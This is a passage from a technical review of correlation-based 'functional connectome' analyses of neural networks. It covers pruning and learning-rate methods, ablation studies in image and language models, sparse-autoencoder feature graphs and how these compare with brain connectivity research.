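These comparisons use only three training runs, each from a different random starting point (seed). He and Songdechakraiwut calculated the intervals by repeatedly resampling the seeds and taking the median. If each seed contributes one value, the lowest and highest values each become the median in 26% of resamples, so the interval always runs from the lowest to the highest. That range contains the true median only 75% of the time, not 95%. When two methods are equally good, one of them still does better on all three seeds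 a quarter of the time.

The results also do not show that the connectome is responsible for the gains, because the baselines omit the obvious control, which is the underlying schedule without the controller. He and Songdechakraiwut tried five ways to measure the change in the connectome. On CIFAR-100, four of them gave the same median advantage over a constant rate, 10.7%, and the fifth gave 8.1%. Either all five capture the same useful signal, or the details of the graph matter little. Testing the average change in correlation would be an easier way to distinguish these explanations than testing a sixth topological distance.

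He and Songdechakraiwut prove that training with the controller converges under standard assumptions. They note that the proof depends only on limits to how far the controller can change the rate, not on which statistic it uses. A controller that changed the rate at random within those limits would therefore have the same guarantee. The proof also requires the underlying schedule's exponent to be greater than 0.5, but the experiments on CIFAR-100 used exactly 0.5.

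### How many inputs does the controller need?

He and Songdechakraiwut tested four probe set sizes on CIFAR-10. They combined eight measurements into one score: three of accuracy, four of the gaps between training, validation and test performance, and one of training time.

| Inputs in the probe set | Composite score |
|---|---|
| 64 | −2.50 |
| 256 | −1.55 |
| 1,024 | 7.55 |
| 2,096 | −3.50 |

They concluded that 1,024 inputs are enough. The drop in the score at 2,096 is strange, though, because a larger probe set makes every correlation more precise. Longer computing time can explain at most 2.8 points of the 11-point drop, because the score standardises each measurement across the four sizes. The rest must come from accuracy and the performance gaps, where variation between a few training runs is a more plausible cause than excessive precision.

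Standardising also removes information about the size of the effect. The four scores always add up to zero, and they would be the same if every difference between probe sizes were ten times smaller. The experiment therefore does not show that 1,024 is the best probe size, and He and Songdechakraiwut themselves used 10,000 inputs for Mini-ImageNet.

### Choosing which units to remove

Pruning a trained network saves memory and computation. Artificial Structure Function Search (ASF-S), the method of Illeperuma and colleagues, uses similarities between output units to decide which hidden units to remove:

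1. For each class, compute the cosine similarities between all pairs of output units, once for images that the network classifies correctly and once for images that it gets wrong.
2. Reduce each similarity matrix to one coordinate per output unit. Subtract the coordinates for wrong answers from those for correct ones.
3. Use principal component analysis to find the main directions in which these differences vary between classes. In the experiments, four directions covered about 90% of the variation.
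4. Score each hidden unit by combining its incoming weights with these directions and the average weights of the output layer.
5. Remove the units that score below a threshold, which can differ between layers, then retrain only the output layer.

If $\mathbf{w}_i$ contains the incoming weights of unit $i$, $\mathbf{u}_k$ is one of the $K$ directions, and $\bar{\mathbf{w}}$ contains the average output weights, the score before rescaling is

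$$s_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|\left\langle \mathbf{w}_i,\; \mathbf{u}_k \odot \bar{\mathbf{w}}\right\rangle\right|$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two lists entry by entry, and the angle brackets mean doing the same and then adding up the products. Both operations require lists of equal length. But in the MNIST network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units, $\mathbf{u}_k$ has 10 entries, $\bar{\mathbf{w}}$ has 100, and $\mathbf{w}_i$ has 784 in the first hidden layer. The formula doesn't specify how to match them, so other researchers could not reproduce the scores from it alone.

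Illeperuma and colleagues also offer a proof that the scores favour units relevant to the task. But they assume that the weights of relevant units satisfy almost the same inequality they set out to prove, so the proof provides no independent support for the claim.

The main result is that ASF-S can remove 70% of a network's parameters and recover the original accuracy without retraining the pruned layers. This happened in two of six cases. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points at 70% sparsity for ASF-S and three earlier pruning methods:

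| Network and dataset | ASF-S | SLIMING | SNOWS | SVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100, MNIST | 0 | – | – | – |
| Conv2Net, CIFAR-10 | 7.74 | 5.05 | 29.0 | 44.13 |
| Conv6Net, CIFAR-10 | 0 | 6.15 | 22.27 | 64.25 |
| Conv2Net, CIFAR-100 | 3.55 | 15.61 | 18.08 | 15.85 |
| Conv6Net, CIFAR-100 | 18.59 | 38.00 | 42.06 | 43.48 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 20.46 | 48.68 | 47.25 | 50.55 |

ASF-S lost the least accuracy in four of the five comparisons, but methods that remove the same number of parameters can save different amounts of computation. On CIFAR-100, ASF-S reduced the arithmetic operations of Conv2Net by 33% and of Conv6Net by 48%, whereas the other methods reduced them by 88% and 90%. Both networks therefore performed more than five times as many operations when pruned with ASF-S as when pruned with the other methods.

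### Would random pruning do as well?

Illeperuma and colleagues also compared ASF-S with removing units at random and with removing those with the smallest weights. They report that ASF-S kept accuracy much closer to the original, within 10% at sparsity levels of up to 80%. The detailed figures are harder to interpret because the methods removed different amounts. Conv6Net's accuracy fell by 3.97 points when ASF-S removed 67% of its parameters, and by 21.05 points when pruning by the L2 norm (the square root of a unit's summed squared weights) removed 93%.

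ASF-S also searches over many combinations of thresholds. Some of the resulting networks had the same sparsity but different accuracies, so the number of units removed from each layer matters. A fair test of the scores would compare them with random pruning, using the same number of attempts and removing the same number of units from each layer.

A test on BERT, a language model the researchers used to sort news articles into categories, comes closer to this. They removed the same share of units from the same three layers with every method, then retrained only the part that assigns the category. The original accuracy was 94.54%.

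| Share of units removed from the three layers | ASF-S | Random | L1 norm | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.67% | 94.75% | 94.54% | 94.59% |
| 70% | 94.59% | 94.39% | 94.43% | 94.38% |
| 90% | 94.25% | 94.00% | 94.28% | 94.32% |

With 70% of the units removed, ASF-S was 0.2 percentage points better than random removal, a difference of about 15 articles if the researchers used the standard test set of 7,600. With 90% removed, both weight-based methods did slightly better than ASF-S. The task may be too easy to show differences between the methods, since BERT has 12 such layers and removing 70% of the units in three of them eliminates only about 9% of its parameters.

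The ASF-S score also depends on the size of the weights. Doubling a unit's incoming weights doubles its score before rescaling, regardless of the similarities between output units. If the directions were random instead of derived from the similarity map, the average score would be proportional to a weighted L2 norm, which multiplies each incoming weight by the matching entry of $\bar{\mathbf{w}}$ before squaring it. Comparing ASF-S with such random directions, at equal sparsity in every layer, would show whether the map contributes anything. Illeperuma and colleagues did not report this test. The closest substitute is their BERT comparison with the plain L2 norm, where ASF-S and the L2 norm differ by at most 0.21 points in the table.

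## Does a correlation edge reveal wiring or cause?

A connection between two units is neither necessary nor sufficient for them to correlate. Linear units, which output the weighted sum of their inputs, are the easiest case to work through because one formula gives their correlation exactly.

### The correlation of two linear units

Let $x$ be the list of inputs, $w_i$ the weights of unit $i$, and $b_i$ its constant, so that the unit's activation is $a_i = w_i^\top x + b_i$. Let $S$ be the covariance matrix of the inputs, which has each input's variance on the diagonal and the covariances of pairs elsewhere. Subtracting the means removes the constants, and the covariance of two units is

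$$\operatorname{Cov}(a_i,a_j) = \mathbb{E}\big[w_i^\top (x-\bar x)(x-\bar x)^\top w_j\big] = w_i^\top S\, w_j$$

Setting $j=i$ gives the variance of unit $i$. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{w_i^\top S\, w_j}{\sqrt{w_i^\top S\, w_i}\;\sqrt{w_j^\top S\, w_j}}$$

Suppose one unit has weights (1, 0) and another has weights (0, 1), so each copies one of two inputs. The units have no connection to each other and no input in common. If the inputs have a correlation of 0.8, so do the units. If the inputs are uncorrelated, so are the units. The weights are the same in both cases, so the edge comes entirely from the data.

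Sharing inputs does not guarantee an edge either. With the same correlated inputs, units with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) compute the sum and the difference. The numerator of their correlation is 1 − 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0, so the units are uncorrelated.

Two units can be directly connected and still have zero correlation. Suppose units A and C have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and unit B in the next layer computes A − 1.25C. The covariance of A and B is 1 − 1.25 × 0.8 = 0. But the weight from A to B is 1, and setting A to zero would change B on every input where A is active.

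A nonlinear function can hide a connection too, by producing the V-shaped relationship described earlier. Suppose a unit's activation $x$ is symmetric around zero, and a later unit outputs $|x|$, which a network can build as ReLU($x$) + ReLU($-x$). The covariance is then zero:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(x,|x|) = \mathbb{E}\big[x|x|\big] - \mathbb{E}[x]\,\mathbb{E}\big[|x|\big] = 0$$

The exact cancellation requires the first unit to take negative values. If $x$ is normally distributed and the researcher records ReLU($x$) instead of $x$, the correlation between ReLU($x$) and $|x|$ is 0.52.

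Researchers cannot infer the weights from the graph, because different weights can produce the same correlations. For example, if two inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, units with weights (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) have zero correlation, as do units with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1).

The roundworm *C. elegans* allows a rare comparison in a real nervous system because researchers have mapped its wiring. The blog post *Correlation Isn't Connectivity* compared the wiring diagram with correlations from whole-brain recordings and found no resemblance. The check was informal and used data collected by others, but the correlation formula gives no reason to expect a close match.

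### Four sources of an edge

An edge between units A and B can have several causes, which have different consequences if a researcher silences A by setting its activation to zero:

| Source of the correlation | Example | Effect on B of silencing A |
|---|---|---|
| Shared inputs | A and B are in the same layer and receive neighbouring pixels | None |
| Shared class preference | A detects collars and B detects sleeves in the same layer, so both respond more to coats than to shoes | None |
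| Direct path | A is in the first layer and feeds B in the second | B changes |
| Redundancy | A and B are in the same layer and detect the same curved stroke | None, and the network's output may barely change either |

When two units are in different layers, a researcher can alter the earlier one and measure the change in the later one. This measures the directed influence that neuroscientists call effective connectivity. Such experiments are difficult in a living brain, but in an artificial network they require only another pass through the data. In most published tests, researchers have instead removed units and measured the effect on the network's final output.

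### Why removing a redundant unit may change little

A perfect correlation between two units doesn't determine how much either one matters to the network's output. *Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix et al., 2019) distinguishes redundant units, whose activity is a linear combination of other units' activity, from prunable units, whose removal doesn't change the output much. It proves with constructed networks that either property can occur without the other.

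A small version of their argument uses two identical units with activation $u$, which together contribute $2u$ to a unit in the next layer:

| Outgoing weights of the two copies | Contribution of both | Without the first copy | Without the second copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | $2u$ | 0 | $2u$ |
| 1 and 1 | $2u$ | $u$ | $u$ |
| 11 and −9 | $2u$ | $-9u$ | $11u$ |

The correlation between the copies is 1 in every row. With weights of 1 and 1, removing a copy halves their combined contribution, which often won't change a classifier's answer because the correct category can still score highest. With weights of 11 and −9, the copies' contributions nearly cancel, and removing either copy causes a large error.

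Casper and colleagues trained versions of AlexNet, a convolutional network, that differed only in their width and in how they set the random starting weights. With one kind of starting weights, widening the network made it much more robust to the removal of random units but raised correlations between units only slightly. With the other, widening raised correlations considerably but improved robustness much less.

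*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case of redundancy in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. After the word "an", six neurons in six different layers lead the model to predict a word that starts with a vowel. The researchers silenced nearly all the other neurons of the same type in those layers, then removed members of the group of six. They measured the change in the model's predictions with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.

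With all six neurons in place, the average divergence from the original predictions was 0.06. Removing any single neuron left it between 0.06 and 0.07, but removing all six raised it to 4.56. Even the most influential neuron, which on its own kept the divergence down to 0.68, could be removed with little effect. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting". But in a group of neurons that copies words from earlier in the text, removing one particular neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

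Removing units one at a time can therefore make an important group look useless. Studies of correlated units need to remove whole groups and compare the damage with that from removing other groups of the same size.

### Grouping units by activity or by effect

Two units can respond to different inputs but have the same effect on the output. For example, one unit might detect sevens with a crossbar and another sevens without one. They are rarely active on the same image, but both raise the score for the digit 7. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) tested how often groups of units based on activity match groups based on effect.

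They trained 270 fully connected networks on MNIST, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, and kept the 249 with at least 80% accuracy. For each layer, they calculated the similarity of every pair of units in eight ways. Four "upstream" measures were based on how the units respond to inputs, including the absolute Pearson correlation, which is the edge weight of a functional connectome. Four "downstream" measures were based on how small changes in the units' activations affect the output or the training error. They then used an algorithm to group the units by each measure.

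The upstream measures largely agreed with one another about which units belong together, and so did the downstream measures. But the upstream measures agreed little with the downstream ones, even though both came from the same layer of the same network. A comparison with 500 untrained networks showed that training reduced this mismatch only slightly.

These networks were small, and the downstream measures describe small changes rather than the removal of a unit. Still, this is direct evidence that units grouped together in a correlation graph need not have a common effect.

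Lange and colleagues also found that dropout made the groups more distinct, because units within a group became near-copies of one another. The effect was stronger in the first hidden layer than in the second. Kerby and colleagues found more redundancy only in later layers, but they measured how much information a whole layer shares rather than how clearly it divides into groups.

### Removing correlated groups from image networks

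In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) built two graphs of each image classifier, one from its weights and one from the squared rank correlations between its units' activations before ReLU. They divided each graph into clusters and split the clusters by layer. They then removed each resulting group of units in turn and compared the loss of test accuracy with the losses from removing 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

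They summarised the comparisons in two ways. If $p_i$ is the rank of group $i$ among its random counterparts, as a fraction that is small for the most damaging groups, the Fisher statistic of $n$ groups is

$$F = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i$$

Its expected value is 0.98 if the groups are no different from random ones, and a few very damaging groups can raise it considerably. The effect measure describes the typical group instead. It is the average of $2x/(x+\mu)$, where $x$ is the accuracy lost by removing a group and $\mu$ is the average loss for its random counterparts. A value of 1 means the two losses are equal.

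The table shows the results for clusters that could span the whole network before the researchers split them by layer:

| Network and dataset | Fisher statistic, correlation graph | Fisher statistic, weight graph | Effect, correlation graph | Effect, weight graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.46 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 1.12 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.73 | 1.29 | 1.08 | 0.84 |
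| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.40 | 1.50 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.89 | 2.54 | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.30 | 1.42 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

The correlation graphs contained more highly damaging groups than chance would produce. But the typical correlated group was clearly more important than a random group only in VGG-16, and it was less important in the fully connected and CIFAR-10 networks. Redundancy may be one reason, since a group of near-copies may carry a single feature, whereas a random group of the same size contains parts of many features.

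Hod and colleagues found no clear difference in how well the method worked with a graph built from the weights alone or one built from correlations, although the correlation graph required running the network on data.

In all five networks, the damage from removing correlated groups varied less between classes than the damage from removing random ones. This counts against the idea that tightly correlated groups specialise in particular classes.

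In another test, Hod and colleagues optimised an image to activate all the units in a group. In the CIFAR-10 network, these images activated correlated groups about twice as strongly as random groups, but activated groups from the weight graph less strongly than random ones. Correlated groups had little or no advantage in the other networks. As in the experiment by Lange and colleagues, correlation was better at finding units that respond to the same inputs than at finding units that matter together for the output.

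### Masking functional networks in language models

In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) searched for functional networks with independent component analysis, a standard method in fMRI research. It separates the recorded activity into statistically independent sources, and the neurons that contribute most to a source form a network. Like correlation-based methods, it groups neurons that are active together, but it does so without thresholding pairwise correlations.

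The researchers trained the language model GPT-2 to sort news articles into categories, and it reached 86.1% accuracy. They then masked ten functional networks by setting their neurons to zero. Together, these networks contained less than 2% of the 9,216 neurons, but masking them all reduced accuracy to 55.6%. Masking a random 15% of the neurons reduced it only to 84.9%.

The networks differed greatly in importance. Masking one network of 36 neurons reduced accuracy to 57.5%, but six of the ten networks could each be masked with a loss of at most 2.2 percentage points. Belonging to a functional network therefore does not by itself make a neuron important.

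The random control removed many more neurons than masking the networks did, so the number of neurons removed cannot explain the result. But the control did not match the networks' neurons by layer or strength of activity, and most of the networks' neurons were in the deeper layers. In the larger models, Qwen2.5-3B and ChatGLM3-6B, masking the networks reduced most scores to zero or near zero, which is below what guessing would achieve on several of the tasks. The models could no longer produce usable answers, which suggests a general breakdown rather than the loss of a particular function.

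Zheng and colleagues compared the effects of silencing highly correlated neurons and highly active ones in the middle layer of five Qwen2.5 models. The correlated neurons, which they call hubs, were the 1% with the strongest overall correlations to the others. Silencing the hubs reduced accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, by 45.4% in the smallest model and 69.8% in the largest. Silencing random neurons changed accuracy by less than 1%. Silencing the most active neurons reduced it by at least 20%, but always by less than silencing the hubs.

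This is good evidence that a neuron's correlations can help predict its importance beyond what its activity level predicts, but it doesn't show that the model uses the edges. Every edge in these graphs joins neurons in the same layer, so silencing a hub tests the neuron, not its correlations. The damage may also be too general to reveal a specific role. If the reductions are relative, a model that normally scores 80% would fall to about 24%, which is no better than guessing among four options.

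A better-matched control disables the same number of random neurons in every layer. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) used this control to test neurons linked to grammar. Disabling the grammar neurons, which were 1.1% of the model's neurons, changed the grammatical category of the next word in 41.2% of cases, compared with 3.6% for the random neurons.

The effect of masking neurons also depends on what value replaces their activations. In *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?* (2026), setting the chosen neurons to zero raised accuracy, while replacing their activations with the average had little effect on most tasks. Only a masking rule that the researchers tuned on separate data consistently lowered accuracy. The result of a single masking method is therefore weak evidence about whether a group of neurons matters.

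Shilov and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between grouping neurons by activity and by effect. For each prompt, they selected the five highest-scoring neurons in every layer. They then linked neurons that were selected together unusually often and used an algorithm to divide the resulting graph into groups. They counted a group as explaining a prompt if silencing it changed the prediction substantially, keeping it while silencing most other neurons in the same layers changed the prediction little, and the layers themselves mattered for the prediction.

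They tried several ways of scoring the neurons. Some scores used only the activation. Others used the gradient, which measures how much the prediction would change if the activation changed slightly. The table shows the share of about 850,000 prompts that up to 10,000 groups explained:

| Score used to select neurons | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation multiplied by gradient | 9.94% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
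| Activation alone (three versions) | 2.53–2.74% |
| Control: neurons shuffled between groups | 2.91% |

Groups based on activation alone did no better than the shuffled groups. This control was demanding because Shilov and colleagues made it by shuffling their best groups, which contained neurons that already mattered for many predictions. The edges in their graph were also counts of how often neurons appeared together in the top five, not Pearson correlations. Even so, using information about each neuron's effect produced clearly better groups than using activity alone.

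Some applications do not need a causal interpretation. *FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) uses functional networks to detect whether one language model is derived from another. It runs the same texts through both models and correlates the activity of each network in one with that of each network in the other. For LLaMA2-7B and its chat version, the best-matching pair of networks had a correlation of 0.95. With 64 networks per model, this is the highest of 4,096 correlations, so it is meaningful only when compared with the highest correlations between unrelated models.

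### Units that respond to several features

Correlation graphs usually treat each unit as one node, but a polysemantic unit helps represent several features, such as curved strokes and a particular texture. This can happen when a network represents more features than it has units. The features then correspond to directions that combine many units. *What Cohort INRs Encode and Where to Freeze Them* (2026) describes this arrangement, which is called superposition.

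An edge to such a unit may reflect only one of the unit's several roles. Suppose unit A's activation is the sum of two independent, equally variable features, F and G. A correlates at 0.71 with a unit that carries only F, but the correlation rises to 1 on a probe set in which G is constant. A unit whose activation is F − G carries the same two features as A, but its correlation with A is zero when both features vary.

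Polysemantic units also cause problems for clustering. If unit A shares F with one group and G with another, an algorithm that puts each unit in exactly one group has to separate A from some of its partners. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that their method has this limitation, and they reduce it by combining groups from several levels of detail.

Researchers can instead use features as nodes. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a candidate feature, and researchers can correlate its strength across inputs with that of other features.

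Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, built such a graph for the language model Gemma 2 2B. They used autoencoders with 16,384 features per layer and selected the five most active at each token of a prompt. They linked features in neighbouring layers if their Pearson correlation across the tokens exceeded 0.9, then removed features that were active in many unrelated texts. The remaining features formed connected components, some of which corresponded to a concept, such as China, or a relation, such as "capital city".

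To test these components, they suppressed the one for the question's actual content and strengthened another. For example, if the model received a question about China's capital, suppressing the China component and strengthening the Nigeria component should produce the answer "Abuja". The table shows how often the answer changed as intended:

| Task and method | Concept changed | Relation changed | Both changed |
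|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts, whole components | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Country facts, strongest single feature | 83% | 83% | 75% |
| Word translation, whole components | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb changes, whole components | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The components were also fairly specific to country facts. Suppressing them left accuracy at 93% on the translation task and 100% on the verb task.

These are strong causal results, but correlation alone did not produce them. The correlations supplied candidate components, and the researchers chose the relevant ones by hand, partly by observing what happened when they suppressed them. Usually only two or three components per prompt had a marked effect on the output. The comparison of whole components with single features also doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from changing more features at once. Random groups of equally active features would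 have been a useful control.

In a short prompt, even a correlation above 0.9 can also be weak evidence of wiring or cause. Two sparse features that are active only on the word "China" correlate almost perfectly, even if they represent different things. The autoencoders analyse a running total that each layer adds to, so the same information can appear in neighbouring layers without further computation.

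Learned features do not always have a single meaning. Deng and colleagues found no feature labeled as related to Spain in the components for prompts about Spain, but some components for the word "beautiful" included features labeled as related to Scotland. Another language model wrote the labels, so poor labeling may explain some of the mismatch.

Other feature graphs map what a model has learned without testing causes. In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026), a graph of features that occur together reproduced the chapters and subchapters of a textbook, although the method did not use those labels. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) applied a similar method to models of single-cell data. It kept an edge only if the features were active together more often than in randomly shuffled data, a control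 that many correlation graphs lack. The features reflected biological knowledge but little of how genes regulate one another.

*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) groups features by their role instead of their activity. It starts from circuits, which are sets of features that contribute to a particular behaviour. It then links features that repeatedly fall into the same part of a simplified circuit.

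Single units can still be suitable nodes for some behaviours. Shilov and colleagues cite 2026 work on subject–verb agreement by Arora and others, who found that circuits of individual neurons were as small and as faithful to the model's behaviour as circuits of learned features. However, Arora and others selected neurons by their contribution to the output, not by their correlations.

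## Where does the comparison with brain networks hold, and where does it fail?

Brains and artificial networks are both large systems whose behaviour is hard to predict from a list of their connections, and in both, activity changes rapidly over relatively stable connections. Songdechakraiwut and Wu extend this parallel to their experiments by likening regularisation, which changes a network's weights, to the factors that alter a brain's fibres. They also liken feeding a network one class of digits at a time to showing a person different visual stimuli. Liu and colleagues, who look for functional networks in language models, treat the outputs of artificial neurons like fMRI signals because both reflect a response to stimuli.

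Tools from brain research also work on artificial networks without modification, because calculating a spanning tree, a clustering coefficient or a Wasserstein distance requires only a matrix of correlations. The same tools would work just as well on correlations between share prices. Whether a result means the same thing in a brain and in an artificial network depends on what produces the correlations.

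### Moments in a scanner and images in a dataset

The samples in a brain scan are successive moments, while those in an image classifier are images in an arbitrary order. This difference does not affect the Pearson coefficient, which ignores order. Liu and colleagues note in their benchmark of 239 pairwise statistics that cutting or rearranging a scan's time points causes problems for measures of rhythm but not for Pearson correlation.

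Brain researchers can ask whether one region's activity follows another's after a delay, or whether two regions oscillate together. These questions about timing do not apply to an image classifier, because shuffling the images would change any such delay or rhythm but leave the network and its functional connectome the same.

The most common kind of brain connectome has no counterpart in a feedforward network. Researchers usually record it while volunteers rest in the scanner without a task, so the correlations reflect spontaneous activity, which a feedforward network doesn't have. If the network receives the same blank image 1,000 times, each unit's activation is the same every time, and every correlation is undefined.

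Spontaneous activity contributes to a brain's graph even during a task, whereas all of a feedforward network's graph comes from its response to the inputs. Rasero, Betzel and colleagues (2024), in *Similarity in evoked responses does not imply similarity in macroscopic network states*, scanned 242 healthy adults at rest and during two tasks that require people to ignore misleading information. After the researchers accounted for the effects of the task conditions, the remaining pattern of correlations in each task closely resembled the resting pattern (correlations of 0.85 and 0.86), so much of a brain's graph is present whatever the person is doing.

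### Signal correlation and noise correlation

Neuroscientists who record individual neurons distinguish signal correlation from noise correlation. Signal correlation measures how similarly two neurons' average responses change from one stimulus to another. Noise correlation measures how similarly their responses fluctuate across trials with the same stimulus. *Understanding Sensory Information Processing Through Simultaneous Multi-area Population Recordings* explains that neurons tend to share these fluctuations, so if one neuron fires more than usual on a trial, others probably do too.

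Let $y_i(s,k)$ be the response of neuron $i$ to stimulus $s$ on trial $k$. It is the sum of the neuron's average response to that stimulus, $\mu_i(s)$, and a fluctuation, $\varepsilon_i(s,k)$. Following the definitions in *Visual information is broadcast among cortical areas in discrete channels*, which used 72 kinds of moving stripes as stimuli, the two correlations are

$$r_{\text{signal}} = \operatorname{corr}(\mu_i,\mu_j), \qquad r_{\text{noise}} = \operatorname{corr}(\varepsilon_i,\varepsilon_j)$$

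They can even have opposite signs. Suppose two neurons respond to two stimuli, each shown twice:

| | Stimulus 1, first trial | Stimulus 1, second trial | Stimulus 2, first trial | Stimulus 2, second trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Neuron B | 8 | 10 | 4 | 6 |

A's average response rises from 5 to 9 while B's falls from 9 to 5, so the signal correlation is −1. Within each stimulus, both neurons respond more strongly on the second trial, so the noise correlation is +1. Correlating all four responses without separating the two parts gives −0.6. With equal numbers of trials, the covariances add up:

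$$\operatorname{Cov}(y_i,y_j) = \operatorname{Cov}(\mu_i,\mu_j) + \operatorname{Cov}(\varepsilon_i,\varepsilon_j)$$

Here the total covariance is −4 + 1 = −3, and each neuron has a variance of 4 + 1 = 5.

A trained network without random components gives the same activations every time it receives the same image, so its functional connectome contains signal correlation but no noise correlation. This is still true if each class's average activation is subtracted before correlating, because the remaining variation comes from differences between images of the same class, which are also part of the signal.

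This limits how closely the graph can resemble a brain's, because noise correlations can reflect synaptic connections or changes that affect a whole population of neurons. The two kinds of correlation can be related, though. *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex* found that, in the visual cortex of awake monkeys, neurons with more similar average responses also tended to have more strongly correlated spontaneous activity.

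Researchers could give an artificial network an equivalent of noise correlation by leaving dropout on after training and feeding in the same image many times. Suppose two linear units receive activations $a_m$ from the previous layer through the weights $w_{im}$ and $w_{jm}$, and dropout sets each of these activations to zero independently with probability $p$. If no other layer uses dropout, the covariance of the two units across repetitions is

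$$\operatorname{Cov}(\varepsilon_i,\varepsilon_j) = p(1-p)\sum_m w_{im}\,w_{jm}\,a_m^2$$

Unlike the signal covariance, the noise covariance does not depend on how the inputs vary together across the dataset. Two units without a common input have a noise covariance of zero, however similarly they respond to the images. A graph of noise correlations would therefore show more about shared wiring than an ordinary functional connectome.

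### Brain regions, units and the problem of matching

The nodes also differ in scale. Honey, Sporns and colleagues (2009), in *Predicting human resting-state functional connectivity from structural connectivity*, divided the cortex of five people into 998 regions of about 1.5 square centimetres, each containing many neurons. An artificial neuron is far simpler than such a region, so the region's closest counterpart may be a large group of artificial neurons, or even a whole layer. Graphs of individual artificial neurons are closer in scale to graphs from recordings of individual biological neurons.

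Researchers can compare different people's brains because an atlas assigns the same name to roughly the same place in each one. The match is imperfect, and Honey and colleagues found that averaging across people removed less noise with 998 regions than with 66, because the shape of the cortex differs from person to person.

Units in separately trained networks do not have even this approximate match, because swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with all their weights, does not change the network's function. A layer of 100 units can therefore be ordered in about $9 \times 10^{157}$ equivalent ways.

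This problem affects averages as well as comparisons. Songdechakraiwut and Wu show the average connectome for each training method. An entry in an average brain connectome describes the same two regions in different people, but an entry in an average over separately trained networks combines a different, arbitrary pair of units from each network. The average can therefore show little beyond the typical strength of correlations within and between layers.

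### Loops without feedback, and two meanings of "dynamic"

Songdechakraiwut and Wu suggest that cycles in the graph represent interactions that may be associated with information propagation and feedback control. Feedback requires a signal to return to its source, and a feedforward network has no path for this. A cycle of correlations shows only that several units vary together. The number of independent cycles in the complete graph depends only on the number of units, so training does not change it.

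Conversely, real feedback does not guarantee a correlation. Suppose units A and B influence each other with a delay of one step:

$$A_{t+1} = 0.5\,B_t + e_t, \qquad B_{t+1} = 0.5\,A_t + f_t$$

where $e_t$ and $f_t$ are independent random inputs with a mean of zero and equal variance. Once the system has settled, the covariance $c$ of A and B at the same moment must satisfy $c = 0.25c$, so it is zero. But A's activity has a correlation of 0.5 with B's activity one step earlier, and the reverse is also true. A Pearson graph would miss the feedback entirely, while a graph of delayed correlations would detect it.

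The word "dynamic" also means different things in the two fields. In brain research, dynamic functional connectivity usually means that correlations change during a scan, over seconds or minutes, while the fibres stay almost the same. Wu and colleagues borrow the term for a series of graphs, one per training epoch. The weights change between epochs, so these graphs reflect learning rather than the changing activity of a fixed network. A closer parallel in brain research would be comparing infants with adults. Turk-Browne describes a finding that the hubs of infants' brain networks lie in areas for sensation and movement, unlike those of adults.

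### What neuroscientists have learned about their own measure

The analogy between weights and fibres is less useful because fibres only partly predict correlations in the brain. Honey and colleagues measured fibre connections and functional connectivity in the same people. The strength of the fibre connections had a correlation of 0.66 with functional connectivity when they divided the cortex into 66 regions, and 0.36 when they divided it into 998. Squaring these values shows that a linear relationship explains 44% of the variation with 66 regions and 13% with 998.

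Inferring the fibres from the correlations is much harder. With a threshold low enough to detect 80% of the direct connections, Honey and colleagues would also have wrongly detected more than 40% of the unconnected pairs. Unconnected pairs were about 30 times as common as connected ones, so the share of inferred connections that are genuine is only about

$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 30 \times 0.4} = 0.06$$

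The researchers then simulated a brain, using the measured fibres as its wiring, so the true connections were known and there was no scanner noise. At the threshold that detected 80% of the true connections, only about 28% of the inferred connections were genuine. Better scanners would therefore not solve the problem. Indirect communication partly explains the errors. Among pairs of regions joined only through an intermediate region, those with stronger indirect routes tended to have stronger functional connectivity (correlation 0.29).

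The result also depends on how researchers measure functional connectivity. Liu and colleagues used 239 different statistics to map functional connectivity in resting scans of 326 healthy young adults, then tried to predict each kind of map from the fibre network and the distances between regions. The predictions explained between 0% and 25% of the variation, depending on the statistic. They point out that functional connectivity is a statistical construct, so there is no true map to check the others against.

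**Reliability.** Without a true map, many studies test whether a second scan gives the same result, as *Using fingerprinting as a testbed for strategies to improve reproducibility* explains. The usual measure is the intraclass correlation, which in its simplest form is the share of the variation that comes from lasting differences between people:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between people}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between people}} + \sigma^2_{\text{between scans}}}$$

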